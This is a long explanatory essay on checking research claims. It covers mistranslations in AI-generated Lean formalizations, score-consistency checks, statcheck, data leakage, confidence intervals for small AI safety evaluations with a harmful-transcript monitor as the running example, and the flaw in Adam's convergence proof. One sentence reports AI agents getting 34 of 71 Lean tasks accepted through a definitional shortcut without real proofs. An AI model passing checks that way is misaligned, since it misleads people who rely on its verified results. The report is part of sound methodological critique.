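A paper from ICALP 2026, a conference on theoretical computer science, claims that an extra rule makes a system of proof rules more powerful. Gemini 4 objected that the extra rule already follows from the original ones, so adding it changes nothing. The objection puts three claims in doubt, and Gemini 4 offered no repair. But the objection could also result from a mistranslation. If the Lean version of the extra rule is weaker than the paper's, it may follow from the original rules even though the paper's version doesn't. Someone has to compare the two versions to find out.

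At least one author has publicly confirmed an error that the project found, a faulty step in the proof of a lemma in a 2018 paper. The author also agreed with the easy fix in the project's entry, and suspected that the referees, because the lemma is true, had read the passage too quickly. This is good evidence that the project finds real mistakes in proofs, but it doesn't help to estimate how many of the 1,109 refutations are correct, because the error didn't make the lemma false.

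### How a valid counterexample can miss the paper

A translation can easily go wrong, as the bound for the monitor that flagged all 300 harmful transcripts shows. For n independent tests without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate was 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Suppose an AI translates this theorem into Lean for every natural number n and forgets to require at least one test. Lean counts 0 as a natural number and defines division by zero as 0. With no tests, the exponent 1/n is therefore 0, and the upper bound on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^0 = 0.

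For n = 0 tests, the Lean theorem states with 95% confidence that the monitor never misses anything. This is false for any monitor that sometimes misses, so n = 0 is a valid counterexample in Lean. The original theorem is still fine, because no reader would apply it to an empty test.

Google DeepMind warns on the project's site that the match between papers and Lean statements is experimental and needs human verification. The warning also covers the wording of "megatheorems", major results that the papers cite. If a formalization assumes a false version of one of these results, Lean can derive anything from it, including the negation of a true theorem. miho adds that a flag can result from an overlooked condition or an older version of the paper.

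*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) looked for such errors in five widely used collections of Lean problems for testing AI provers. Including copies and revisions, the collections come in 13 versions with about 10,000 problems. Automated checks produced 4,833 warnings, most of which a human still needs to judge. For 398 defects, however, the checks also produced a proof, such as a counterexample or a demonstration that the conditions contradict each other.

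| Defect | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | "Positive integer" becomes "natural number", which includes 0 | A true theorem becomes false |
| Lean's arithmetic | 2 − 3 = 0 in the natural numbers, 2/0 = 0, √−1 = 0 | A true theorem becomes false, or a false one true |
| Missing part | The Lean version has an inequality but not the question of when both sides are equal | The theorem becomes easier to prove |
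| Contradictory conditions | No object can meet all the conditions | Lean accepts any conclusion |
| Error in the original | A formula has two variables swapped | The translation is false because the original is |

The 398 proven defects amount to about four per 100 problems, close to the share of Formal Papers entries with a refuted key result. The problems come mainly from competitions and textbooks, where false statements are presumably rare, so mistranslation alone might produce refutations at roughly the rate in DeepMind's project. The comparison is rough. Ammanamanchi and colleagues caution that their counts are not error rates, because several of the 13 versions contain the same problems, and not all the proven defects are counterexamples. Gemini 4 may also translate better than whoever wrote the benchmarks, but a paper has many more definitions to get wrong than a competition problem.

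One problem in the audit had errors in both the original and the translation. It gave the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)^n, where u = y − 2x, but the left side should be u + x√3. For example, x = 0 and y = 1 solve the equation and give u = 1. Then x + u√3 is √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3, while u + x√3 is 1, which is the zeroth power.

The Lean version also left out the definition of u, so it stated that the formula holds for every integer u and every n. This is false, since x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 0 give 0 = 1. The original is also wrong, but this counterexample shows only the translator's mistake.

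Some differences between a paper and its translation are harmless. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticize the Lean version of a linear algebra exercise for omitting the condition that the space V is finite-dimensional, which they call necessary. The exercise is to show that V has a subspace that a linear map T sends onto its full range, and that shares only the zero vector with the subspace T sends to zero. Such a subspace exists in any dimension if one accepts the axiom of choice, as Lean's mathematical library does, so the Lean theorem is true and more general than the exercise.

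### Mistranslations that hide an error

A mistranslation can also make a false theorem provable. One benchmark problem in the audit required that a sequence have no period shorter than N. The Lean version allowed a period of 0, which every sequence has, so no sequence could meet the condition. Lean would therefore accept a proof of any claim about sequences that meet it.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) gives a similar example from kinetic theory, which models gases as moving particles. A human reviewer noticed that a class of functions in the formal statement contained only the zero function, which made the statement trivially true. In another project, a large group of AI agents got 34 of 71 Lean tasks accepted through a shortcut in a definition, without real proofs. So a paper in DeepMind's collection could contain a false theorem even if none of its results were refuted.

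Sometimes the Lean code is correct but covers less than the paper. Of the 290 OpenAI results from October that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 (13%) where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" might assume that the code covers the main theorem.

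A project by Meta shows that AI checks can miss such problems on a large scale. In spring 2026 the company announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues recount what Lean users found in the code. Meta claimed in its paper that 56% of the target statements in one book had a formalization, but the user Jack McCarthy could not find any without a fatal error. Another user found that the AI had proved exactly those parts of an algebraic geometry book that were already in Lean's library. Meta had relied mostly on other AIs to test whether the translations were faithful.

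### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

Even when a paper's claim is stated correctly in Lean, the proof that Lean checks may not be the paper's. Bastounis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, with a wrong proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to write this proof in Lean. It returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, and Lean accepted it.

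Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. The theorem is proved, and they accept that the Lean code proves it. They question whether the written argument is the one that Lean checked, but they don't claim that it is wrong.

One example is a lemma that bounds the solution of an equation by the size of its input F. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean version uses m + 5. Both proofs break F into waves with frequencies k and add up a bound for each wave. Solving the equation can multiply a wave by up to a constant times 1 + |k|, and each extra derivative of F makes up for one such factor. Four extra derivatives therefore leave terms of size 1/(1 + |k|)³, which have a finite sum in two dimensions. The Lean proof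 uses a general result about sums of 1/(1 + |k|)⁴, so it needs one more derivative.

This difference doesn't invalidate the theorem, because F has derivatives of every order. The other main example is a bound on pressure, where the Lean version includes an extra quantity and uses a substantially different argument. It is hard to tell which of the two bounds is stronger.

Cole (2026), in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, reports that Lean's creator, de Moura, considers mistakes in stating a problem serious but is less concerned about a proof that differs from the paper's if the result still holds. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to use the lemma with m + 4 derivatives in another proof, because Lean has checked only the version with m + 5. A safety guarantee can have the same problem, since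 a lemma in the middle of the proof often supplies the constant in the final bound. If the Lean version of that lemma is weaker, the formal theorem may guarantee only a miss rate of at most 2% where the paper claims 1%.

### Can an algorithm guarantee a faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recognize when a faithful translation is possible. In their main example, an author chooses a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

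The remark is elementary algebra, but it makes sense only if N exists. Take p = x₁ + x₂ − n. For every n, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 solve the equation, so no n lacks a solution and N does not exist. A natural translation into Lean compiles anyway, because Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. This gives N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts a theorem about a number that the author never defined.

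A faithful translator would have to work out whether N exists and decline to translate the passage if it doesn't. When the polynomial has nine or more unknowns, no algorithm can always determine whether N exists. The proof uses the fact that, for any computer program, there is a polynomial p for which the equation has a solution exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. N then exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Deciding whether such an input exists is harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program stops on one given input, which no algorithm can solve either.

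The theorem has little bearing on ordinary papers. It rules out a translator that gives the right answer for every polynomial, but it doesn't rule out one that is right about the papers people actually write, or one that never makes a mistake but sometimes gives up. The same limit would apply to a human translator who had to decide, for every polynomial, whether N exists.

A translator could also write the uncertain part into the theorem as a named hypothesis, a step that a formal proof assumes openly. The theorem would then read "if N exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1". Bastounis and colleagues could object that this changes the claim, because the author stated no such condition. But readers would see the condition and could ask the author to prove it.

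Ordinary papers contain hidden assumptions of this kind. The Bayesian learning paper assumed that a minimum exists, much as the author in the example does for N. In the paper's case, one simple counterexample settled the question. The mistranslations found so far mostly involve missing conditions, changed bounds and badly chosen definitions. None of these depends on an unsolvable problem, so better translators and better checks can make them rarer.

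### How much a person has to read

Checking a translation can be much less work than checking a proof. For an OpenAI release of ten proofs, *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) calculated that a person needs to read only 223 lines, or 0.263% of the Lean code, to judge whether the formal statements are faithful, while Lean checks the rest.

Those lines can still be hard to judge. One of the statements is a conjecture by Alain Connes, and checking whether the Lean version captures it takes a specialist in von Neumann algebras who reads Lean fluently and can spend days on it. According to OpenAI's records, no human expert had checked it. Other statements are much longer. Xena mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code.

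Several research groups are building tools to make this reading easier. Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich developed one, HumanLean, after finding mismatches in publications from OpenAI and Axiom Math, and in an audit of 29 other AI-assisted proofs. HumanLean shows which assumptions and outside results a formalization uses. Cole reports that the group formalized nine papers and that human reviewers found no mismatches in them. If these were a random sample, the true share of papers with a mismatch could still be as high as 28%, by the same bound as for the 300 transcripts.

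Other tools leave part of the comparison to fixed rules. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, which uses fixed rules to shortlist Lean statements that might match a sentence in the paper. A language model then compares only those with the sentence. In *Fyan* (2026), a language model collects evidence about each match, and a separate program checks that evidence. The system then traces each mismatch to a particular condition, conclusion or scope. *EconCSLib* (2026), a library for research on economics and computation, provides an interface for people to validate the translated statements.

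These tools show a reader where to look, but in LeanTrail and Fyan a language model still interprets the text. If that model misreads a definition in the same way as the model that translated it, the comparison will show no mismatch. Human readers are a more independent check if they understand both the subject and Lean.

### What the 4% measures

Gemini 4 refuted its own Lean translation of a key result for 4% of the papers in the collection. As with GPT-5's flags, estimating the share of papers with a false key result from that figure would require the precision and recall of Gemini 4's refutations, and nobody has measured either.

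Mistranslation could account for most of the refutations, because when Lean refutes a theorem that experts believe, a wrong definition is one of the first things to suspect. Xena applies similar reasoning to Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that apparently no human has checked carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

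Suppose 1% of papers have a false key result, and Gemini 4 mistranslates a true key result into a false statement in 4% of the rest. If it refutes every false statement, including the mistranslations, it would flag about 5% of papers, close to the total DeepMind's project reports. Only one in five of the flagged papers would have a false key result.

The true share of papers with a false key result could also be higher than 4%. If every flag is correct but Gemini 4 finds only 60% of the false key results, about 7.4% of papers have one. If nine in ten flags are mistranslations and it still finds 60%, the share falls to about 0.7%. We can't tell from the published figures which of these cases is closer to the truth.

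The 75% with lesser remarks is even harder to interpret, because it combines real errors with harmless differences in wording. Both figures also cover mathematics and computer science together, and the reports don't give separate numbers for machine learning, so the estimates by Bianchi and colleagues remain the better guide for that field.

If specialists checked a random sample of 100 of the 1,109 flagged papers and confirmed the refutation in 50, the share of correct flags would be between about 40% and 60%, with 95% confidence. Estimating how many false results Gemini 4 missed would take a much larger sample, because if 1% of the unflagged papers have a false key result, a random sample of 100 would include only about one such paper.

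## Errors in reported statistics and test results

Many safety claims rest on test results alone, with no proof to check. Readers usually can't repeat the tests, but they can check whether the published numbers are consistent with one another. In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) checked 49 papers this way and found errors in 22 of them (45%). The papers dated from 2000 to 2018 and were about models that predict which parts of a program contain defects.

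### Scores that contradict each other

Most scores for a system that sorts cases into two classes come from four counts, which form its confusion matrix. For a monitor, these are the harmful transcripts it flags, the harmful ones it misses, the harmless ones it flags and the harmless ones it lets through. Papers often report only the scores, but readers can recover the counts from a few of them.

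*mlscorecheck* (2023), which describes software for checking reported scores, gives an example with 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases. Suppose these are harmful and harmless transcripts, and a paper reports that a monitor classified them with a sensitivity of 0.81, an accuracy of 0.8464 and an F1 score of 0.4894. Sensitivity is the share of harmful transcripts the monitor flags, so it flagged 81 and missed 19. Accuracy is the share of all 1,100 transcripts it classified correctly, and only 931 correct answers round to 0.8464, so the monitor must have left 850 harmless transcripts unflagged and flagged the other 150.

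| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 81 | 19 |
| Harmless | 150 | 850 |

The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, and these counts allow only one value:

F1 = 2 × 81 / (2 × 81 + 150 + 19) = 162/331 ≈ 0.4894

If the paper had printed 0.5894 instead, at least one of its numbers would have to be wrong. The check can't show which one, or whether the cause is a typo or a faulty script. It also misses any error that affects all the scores equally. For example, if a script drops transcripts where the monitor timed out, the scores computed from the remaining transcripts still agree with each other.

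Shepperd and colleagues recovered the confusion matrices with a similar program and tested them against six rules. One rule is that the share of defective components implied by the scores must match the share the paper reports. Of the 2,456 results, 262 broke a rule, and these came from 16 papers. Many others (823 according to their text, 715 according to a table) came with too little information to check, so the error rate among checkable results was 16% or 15%. Shepperd and colleagues also write that 22 of the 35 papers with checkable matrices contain errors, but their table gives 19, because the other three are among the 14 papers they couldn't check. Both mistakes can be corrected, and neither changes the main count of 22 papers with errors out of 49.

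Seven papers, including one of the 16, had a different error, in an assumption. They ran many significance tests without adjusting the usual threshold of 0.05 for at least some of them. With that threshold, a single test gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no real difference. The papers that used significance tests ran a median of 100. If none of 100 independent tests involved a real difference, the researchers should expect five false positives and would get at least one 99.4% of the time.

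Much of the same team later examined a random sample of 101 papers from 2019 to 2023 in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026). Of the 46 papers with significance tests, 18 (39%) did not correct for multiple tests, compared with seven of 13 (54%) in the first study, but the samples are too small to establish an improvement. Thirty-one of the 101 papers either did not test their models on unseen data or did not make clear whether they had. Only one paper had no issues, though the list of issues included paywalls and missing links to code, which are not errors.

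Fazekas and Kovács found inconsistent scores in about 30% of 100 highly cited papers on medical imaging, according to Destefanis and colleagues, who did not recheck confusion matrices themselves. The available consistency checks now cover 20 common scores, but only four when a paper averages its scores over several datasets, according to *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023).

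### Recomputing p-values in psychology

Psychologists have checked far more papers this way because their journals use a standard format for statistical results. Authors report a test statistic, which measures how far the data are from what would be expected if there were no effect, and its degrees of freedom, which depend mostly on the sample size. Together these determine the p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

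The program statcheck extracts test statistics, degrees of freedom and p-values from an article, recomputes each p-value and compares it with the printed one, allowing for rounding. For example, a t statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.055, which seems to contradict a printed "p < .05". But the 2.0 could have been rounded from 2.05, which gives p = 0.0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

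*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) used a program to check every result it could read, which came to 258,105 results in 16,695 articles from eight journals. In 49.6% of these articles, at least one p-value did not match its test statistic, and in 12.9%, a mismatch changed whether a result was significant. Of the individual results, 9.7% had a mismatch and 1.4% had one that changed significance.

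The share of psychology articles with a mismatch is close to the 46% (16 of 35) that Shepperd and colleagues found among software papers with checkable confusion matrices. The number of results per paper was also similar, with a median of 11 in psychology and 12 in software. If mismatches were spread independently over the psychology results, an article with 11 results would have a 67% chance of containing at least one. The actual share of articles with a mismatch is lower, which suggests that mismatches cluster in certain articles.

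Mismatches that changed whether a result was significant were more common among p-values reported as significant (1.56%) than among those reported as nonsignificant (0.97%). Authors may be less likely to double-check a result they hoped for, or journals may be more likely to publish it. Nuijten and colleagues could not tell which explanation was correct.

### The dispute over statcheck's accuracy

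Some of the clusters come from statcheck itself. *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (Schmidt, 2016) reports that the program flagged 18 results in one of Schmidt's own papers, of which 4 were real mistakes and 14 were false alarms. Schmidt had used a standard correction for repeated measurements on the same people, which lowers the degrees of freedom and so raises the p-value. The flagged paper followed the custom of giving the corrected p-values with the original degrees of freedom. Statcheck recomputed the p-values without the correction and reported mismatches. The results would have passed if Schmidt had wrongly left the correction out.

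Nuijten and colleagues replied with a second study, *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017). They conceded that such corrections are more common than they had first estimated, but found that they don't explain the high error rates. They estimated statcheck's accuracy at 96.2% to 99.9%, and its sensitivity to real mismatches at 85.3% to 100%. Schmidt calculated a sensitivity of only 52% from the same data.

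The two sides used different denominators. Of 1,120 results, statcheck could not read 435, mostly because they deviated from the standard format. This fits the detection rate of roughly 60% in LSE's *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (2018). The program correctly flagged 29 mismatches, and Schmidt estimates that it missed 27. The lower figure of 85.3% is 29 out of 34, so five of the missed mismatches were probably in results the program had read and the other 22 in results it hadn't. The higher figure is more relevant to whether statcheck handles a readable result correctly, while Schmidt's 52% is more relevant to whether a whole paper is free of mismatches.

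The accuracy of at least 96.2% is high partly because few results had a real mismatch. Schmidt estimates that only 5% did, so a program that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time. Only 60% of the program's flags were correct, and the other 19 were false alarms.

The 49.6% figure is probably too high as an estimate of the share of articles with a real mismatch among the results statcheck can read. In 49 articles that were also checked by hand, statcheck found mismatches in 7.2% of results, while the human checkers found them in 4.3%. Part of the gap arose because statcheck counts "p = .000" as an error, since a p-value can't be exactly zero. For mismatches that changed significance, the rates were almost the same, at 1.0% and 0.9%, though they are based on only eight and ten cases. The 12.9% figure, which counts articles with a mismatch of this kind, is more trustworthy than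 the 49.6% and matters more to readers.

In *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, Böschen (2024) used made-up test strings to find further faults in the program. A semicolon in place of a comma makes it overlook a result, and it mistakes many unfamiliar statistics for a chi-square test. Such strings can't show how often these faults matter in real articles. The program still seems useful before publication, when an author can sort out a false alarm quickly. Schmidt, by contrast, learned of the 14 false alarms from a public website. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compares two journals that adopted the program with two similar journals that did not, across more than 7,000 articles, and reports a steep decline in mismatches.

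### Test data that leaks into training

Reported results can be consistent with each other and still be misleading because of data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the model during training. Suppose a company trains its monitor on five rewordings of each of its 30 attack templates and tests it on five other rewordings of each. The monitor may catch every test transcript because its training data included close copies. The upper bound on the miss rate computed from this test could be correct for new rewordings of the same 30 templates but far too low for new attacks.

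Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, also count some less obvious faults as leakage. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Another put tissue images from the same patients in both the training and test sets, although its claim was about new patients.

Their 2023 survey covered 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The latest count, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, is 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 published reviews and last updated in May 2024. The shares vary widely between reviews:

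| Field and year of review | Papers reviewed | Papers with errors | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, 2023 | 171 | 156 (91%) | Improper inputs, training on later data, overlap between training and test cases |
| Computer security, 2022 | 30 | 22 (73%) | No separate test set, improper inputs and others |
| Neuropsychiatry, 2020 | 100 | 53 (53%) | No separate test set, joint processing of training and test data |
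| Software engineering, 2018 | 58 | 11 (19%) | Training on later data |
| Neuroimaging, 2021 | 122 | 18 (15%) | Overlap between training and test cases |

Twenty of the 41 reviews state how many papers they examined. Together, these 20 found errors in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. This is not an error rate for research that uses machine learning, because reviewers tend to look where they expect problems, and the law review alone accounts for more than a quarter of the 560. But most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code, so they probably missed some leaks.

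### Civil war prediction

To find out how much leaks change results, Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed research that predicts civil wars from data such as a country's income and form of government. Of the 12 papers they found with complete code and data, four had leaks. These were the only four that claimed a large advantage for complex models over logistic regression, a much older and simpler method.

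If four of the 12 papers had leaks at random, the chance that they would be the four with the boldest claims is one in 495. Kapoor and Narayanan may have read those four most closely, which would make the match less surprising. But leakage also helps produce bold claims, because complex models are better at picking up the false patterns it creates.

In the first of the four papers, by Muchlinski and colleagues, the leak came from missing data. According to *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2021), an early draft of the study, more than 95% of the values in the test set were missing. Muchlinski and colleagues filled them in with a procedure that used the training and test data together, including the record of which test cases had a war. For example, if poor countries had more wars in the training data, such a procedure would tend to fill in low incomes for the test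 cases with a war. The model could then use those filled-in incomes to identify the wars.

Two later papers took another dataset in which Muchlinski and colleagues had already filled in the missing values, and then split it into training and test data. Wang wrote one of these papers to expose errors in the original code but repeated this error. The models in the fourth paper, by Kaufman and colleagues, used other datasets' records of civil wars as input variables.

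After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In Wang's paper, the advantage in AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random case with a war above a random case without one) fell from 0.14 to 0.01. These errors are substantive for a reader choosing a method.

All four papers appeared in leading political science journals. None of the leaks was visible in the text, and Kapoor and Narayanan found them by reading the code. They propose that authors answer 21 questions about how they separated training from testing, and they found that the answers would have exposed all four leaks. But a reader can't verify the answers without the code.

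Nine of the 12 papers also compared models without reporting a significance test or any measure of uncertainty. One of them had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test data. Its best model had an AUC of 0.85, but Kapoor and Narayanan computed a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95, and none of the differences from the other models was significant.

### Small evaluations of language models

Evaluations of language models often have few test items too. Suppose a model handles 100 dangerous requests without a failure. As with the 300 clean transcripts, the usual error bar, which comes from a normal approximation, has zero width. The exact two-sided 95% interval extends up to the rate at which 100 requests without a failure would happen only 2.5% of the time:

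(1 − p)^100 = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/100) ≈ 0.036

If a test finds no failures in 100 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3.6%, the upper limit of the exact 95% interval. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues prefer because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary, gives almost the same limit, 3.7%. The normal approximation gives an interval of zero width. With one failure in 100, it gives an interval from −1.0% to 3.0%. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end is well below the exact limit of 5.4%.

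The 92.5% coverage that Bowyer and colleagues found with 100 questions is an average over success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The approximation does much worse when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is 1%, 37% of tests with 100 items have no failures, and each produces a zero-width interval that excludes the true rate, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

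A larger test doesn't necessarily solve this. The title of the paper by Bowyer and colleagues warns against using the approximation with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", though they stress that there is no fixed cutoff. If the failure rate is 0.1%, even a test with 1,000 items has a 37% chance of showing no failures. For rare failures, the approximation needs a large enough expected number of failures, which depends on the failure rate as well as the number of items.

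The problem gets worse when a benchmark is split into categories. FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, had around 300 problems in 23 categories when Bowyer and colleagues described it, and some categories had fewer than three problems. If a model passed all three items in one category of a safety test, the exact upper limit for its failure rate in that category would be 71%.

Comparisons between models can also go wrong. Suppose model A fails none of 100 requests and model B fails four of another 100. The normal approximation gives a 95% interval that puts B's failure rate between 0.2 and 7.8 percentage points above A's, so B seems worse. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.12, which is not significant. Bowyer and colleagues consider that test too cautious and recommend a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. It gives a 97% probability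 that B fails more often, just short of the 97.5% at which a two-sided 95% interval would exclude zero.

Bowyer and colleagues agree that the normal approximation is good enough when its assumptions hold, but they note that the alternatives take only a few lines of code and do no worse on large samples. The choice of starting assumption in a Bayesian calculation is a more serious concern. Bowyer and colleagues tested their choice on simulated models that were mostly very good or mostly very bad, and it generally did at least as well as the normal approximation. The exact interval also suits safety claims because its confidence level holds whatever the true failure rate is, as long as the items are independent.

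Bowyer and colleagues write that evaluations of language models rarely report uncertainty, but they give no count. In defect prediction, Destefanis and colleagues found that 32 of the 83 papers that repeated their measurements reported how much the scores varied. A reader can quickly compute an exact confidence interval from just a failure rate and the number of items. An interval for an F1 score is harder to compute because the score isn't a simple average and depends on several counts in the confusion matrix. Destefanis and colleagues therefore recommend that authors publish all confusion matrices in full, which would also make the arithmetic easier to check.

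## Adam's convergence theorem and the correction of the record

Checking published scores for consistency can't reveal a mistake in a proof, and a false theorem can remain accepted for years alongside good experimental results. The best-known example in machine learning is the convergence theorem for Adam, an algorithm for training neural networks. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) introduced both the algorithm and the theorem, and was presented at ICLR in 2015. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) reports that the paper now has nearly 250,000 citations.

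### What Adam does

Training changes a network's parameters in many small steps to reduce its loss. At each step, the algorithm takes a small batch of data and computes the gradient, the slope of the loss for each parameter. Plain gradient descent then moves each parameter downhill by a distance proportional to its gradient. Adam instead keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient gₜ and one of its square:

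mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

It then updates the parameter x with a step size αₜ:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − αₜmₜ/√vₜ

The full algorithm also corrects for starting the averages at zero and adds a tiny constant to the denominator. The settings β₁ and β₂, both between 0 and 1, determine how slowly old gradients fade from the averages. With the usual values of 0.9 and 0.999, m mostly reflects the last 10 or so steps and v the last 1,000. Dividing by √v makes step sizes more even across parameters, so a parameter whose gradient is always 5 moves as far as one whose gradient is always 0.05.

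### The claim about regret

Kingma and Ba's theorem is about regret. At each step t, the algorithm picks a point xₜ before it learns the loss function fₜ. Its regret after T steps is its total loss minus the total loss of x*, the best fixed point in hindsight:

R(T) = Σ [fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(x*)], summed over t = 1 to T

The theorem assumes that the loss functions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below it. It also assumes limits on the gradients and the distances between points, a step size of α/√t, and a β₁ that shrinks over time. Kingma and Ba claimed that, under these assumptions, the average regret R(T)/T is at most a constant divided by √T. In a long enough run, Adam would then do as well on average as the best fixed point.

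The error is in the proof. Part of the bound on the regret is a sum of terms of the form

dₜ² × (√vₜ/αₜ − √vₜ₋₁/αₜ₋₁)

where dₜ is the distance from the current point to the best one. Kingma and Ba replaced every dₜ with the largest possible distance D. The differences in the brackets then cancel one another, apart from a last term that grows slowly enough for the theorem. But this replacement gives an upper bound only if no bracket is negative. If a bracket is −5, dₜ² is 1 and D² is 4, the true term is −5 and its replacement is −20, so the supposed upper bound is too low.

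Reddi, Kale and Kumar identified this step in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019), first presented at ICLR in 2018. A bracket is negative whenever v falls quickly, which can happen when small gradients follow a large one.

Kingma and Ba's appendix also contains a simpler mistake. One lemma bounds the sum of |gₜ|/√t by 2G times the square root of the sum of the squared gradients, where G is the limit on the gradients' size. For a single gradient of 0.1 and G = 0.1, this would mean that 0.1 is at most 0.02. Replacing 2G with √(1 + ln T), where T is the number of gradients, corrects the lemma. No similar change can correct the theorem itself, because Reddi and colleagues found a counterexample that meets its conditions on β₁ and β₂.

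### Three steps in the wrong direction

In the counterexample, x must stay between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx at every third step and −x at the other two, with C above 2. The losses in each cycle add up to (C − 2)x, so the best fixed value of x is −1. The gradients are C, −1 and −1, so plain gradient descent would move C units to the left and two to the right per cycle.

Reddi and colleagues set β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²). For C = 3, β₂ is 0.1, and v soon settles into a repeating pattern:

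| Step in the cycle | Gradient | v | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8.21 | 1.05α to the left |
| 2 | −1 | 1.72 | 0.76α to the right |
| 3 | −1 | 1.07 | 0.97α to the right |

The net move is 0.68α to the right per cycle. The large gradient raises v immediately, so Adam divides 3 by 2.86, the square root of 8.21. One step later, most of that gradient's contribution to v has decayed, and Adam divides the next gradient by only 1.31. The two small gradients together therefore move Adam further than the large one does, and it drifts to +1. Its loss there is 2 higher per cycle than at −1, so its average regret approaches 2/3 instead of zero.

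The same happens for every C above 2. At the step with gradient C, v is at least (1 − β₂)C², so the move to the left is at most α/√(1 − β₂). At the other two steps, v is at most β₂C² + 1 − β₂, which equals 2(1 − β₂) for the chosen β₂. Each move to the right is therefore at least α/√(2(1 − β₂)), and the two together total at least √2 times the largest possible move to the left. The factor of √2 allows for the shrinking step size.

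That allowance is too small in the first cycle, where the step sizes are α, α/√2 and α/√3, so one inequality in the refutation's published proof fails there. The error is small and repairable, because v starts at zero and a direct calculation with its actual values shows that a point starting at +1 still returns to +1.

Reddi and colleagues also added a rule, absent from Kingma and Ba's version, that stops the point at the edge of the interval if a move would take it outside. The counterexample doesn't depend on this rule, because a loss that rose steeply beyond +1 would also keep the point there.

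A β₂ of 0.1 is far from the usual 0.999, but Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, which includes the usual settings, there is a problem on which Adam fails. They also tested Adam with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99 on a problem where the gradient was 1010 at one step in every 101 and −10 at the others. Adam again ended up at +1.

Heilman and Mohanty extended the result to every β₁ and β₂ below 1. They used the three-step cycle with a C only slightly above 2, and showed that the slopes can also come in random order. Their formulas for m and v imply that, with the usual settings, C can exceed 2 by only about 0.00005, which leaves an average regret below 0.00004. This is enough to disprove the theorem that the average regret goes to zero, but too small to notice when training a network. Longer cycles can produce a larger average regret, which approaches 0.2 in the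 test with 101 steps.

### A fix that needed fixing

Reddi and colleagues proposed a modified algorithm, AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far. In the example with C = 3, the largest v is about 8.21, so AMSGrad moves 1.05α to the left and then 0.35α to the right twice, drifting towards −1. Because the largest v never falls and the step size only shrinks, none of the brackets in the proof can be negative.

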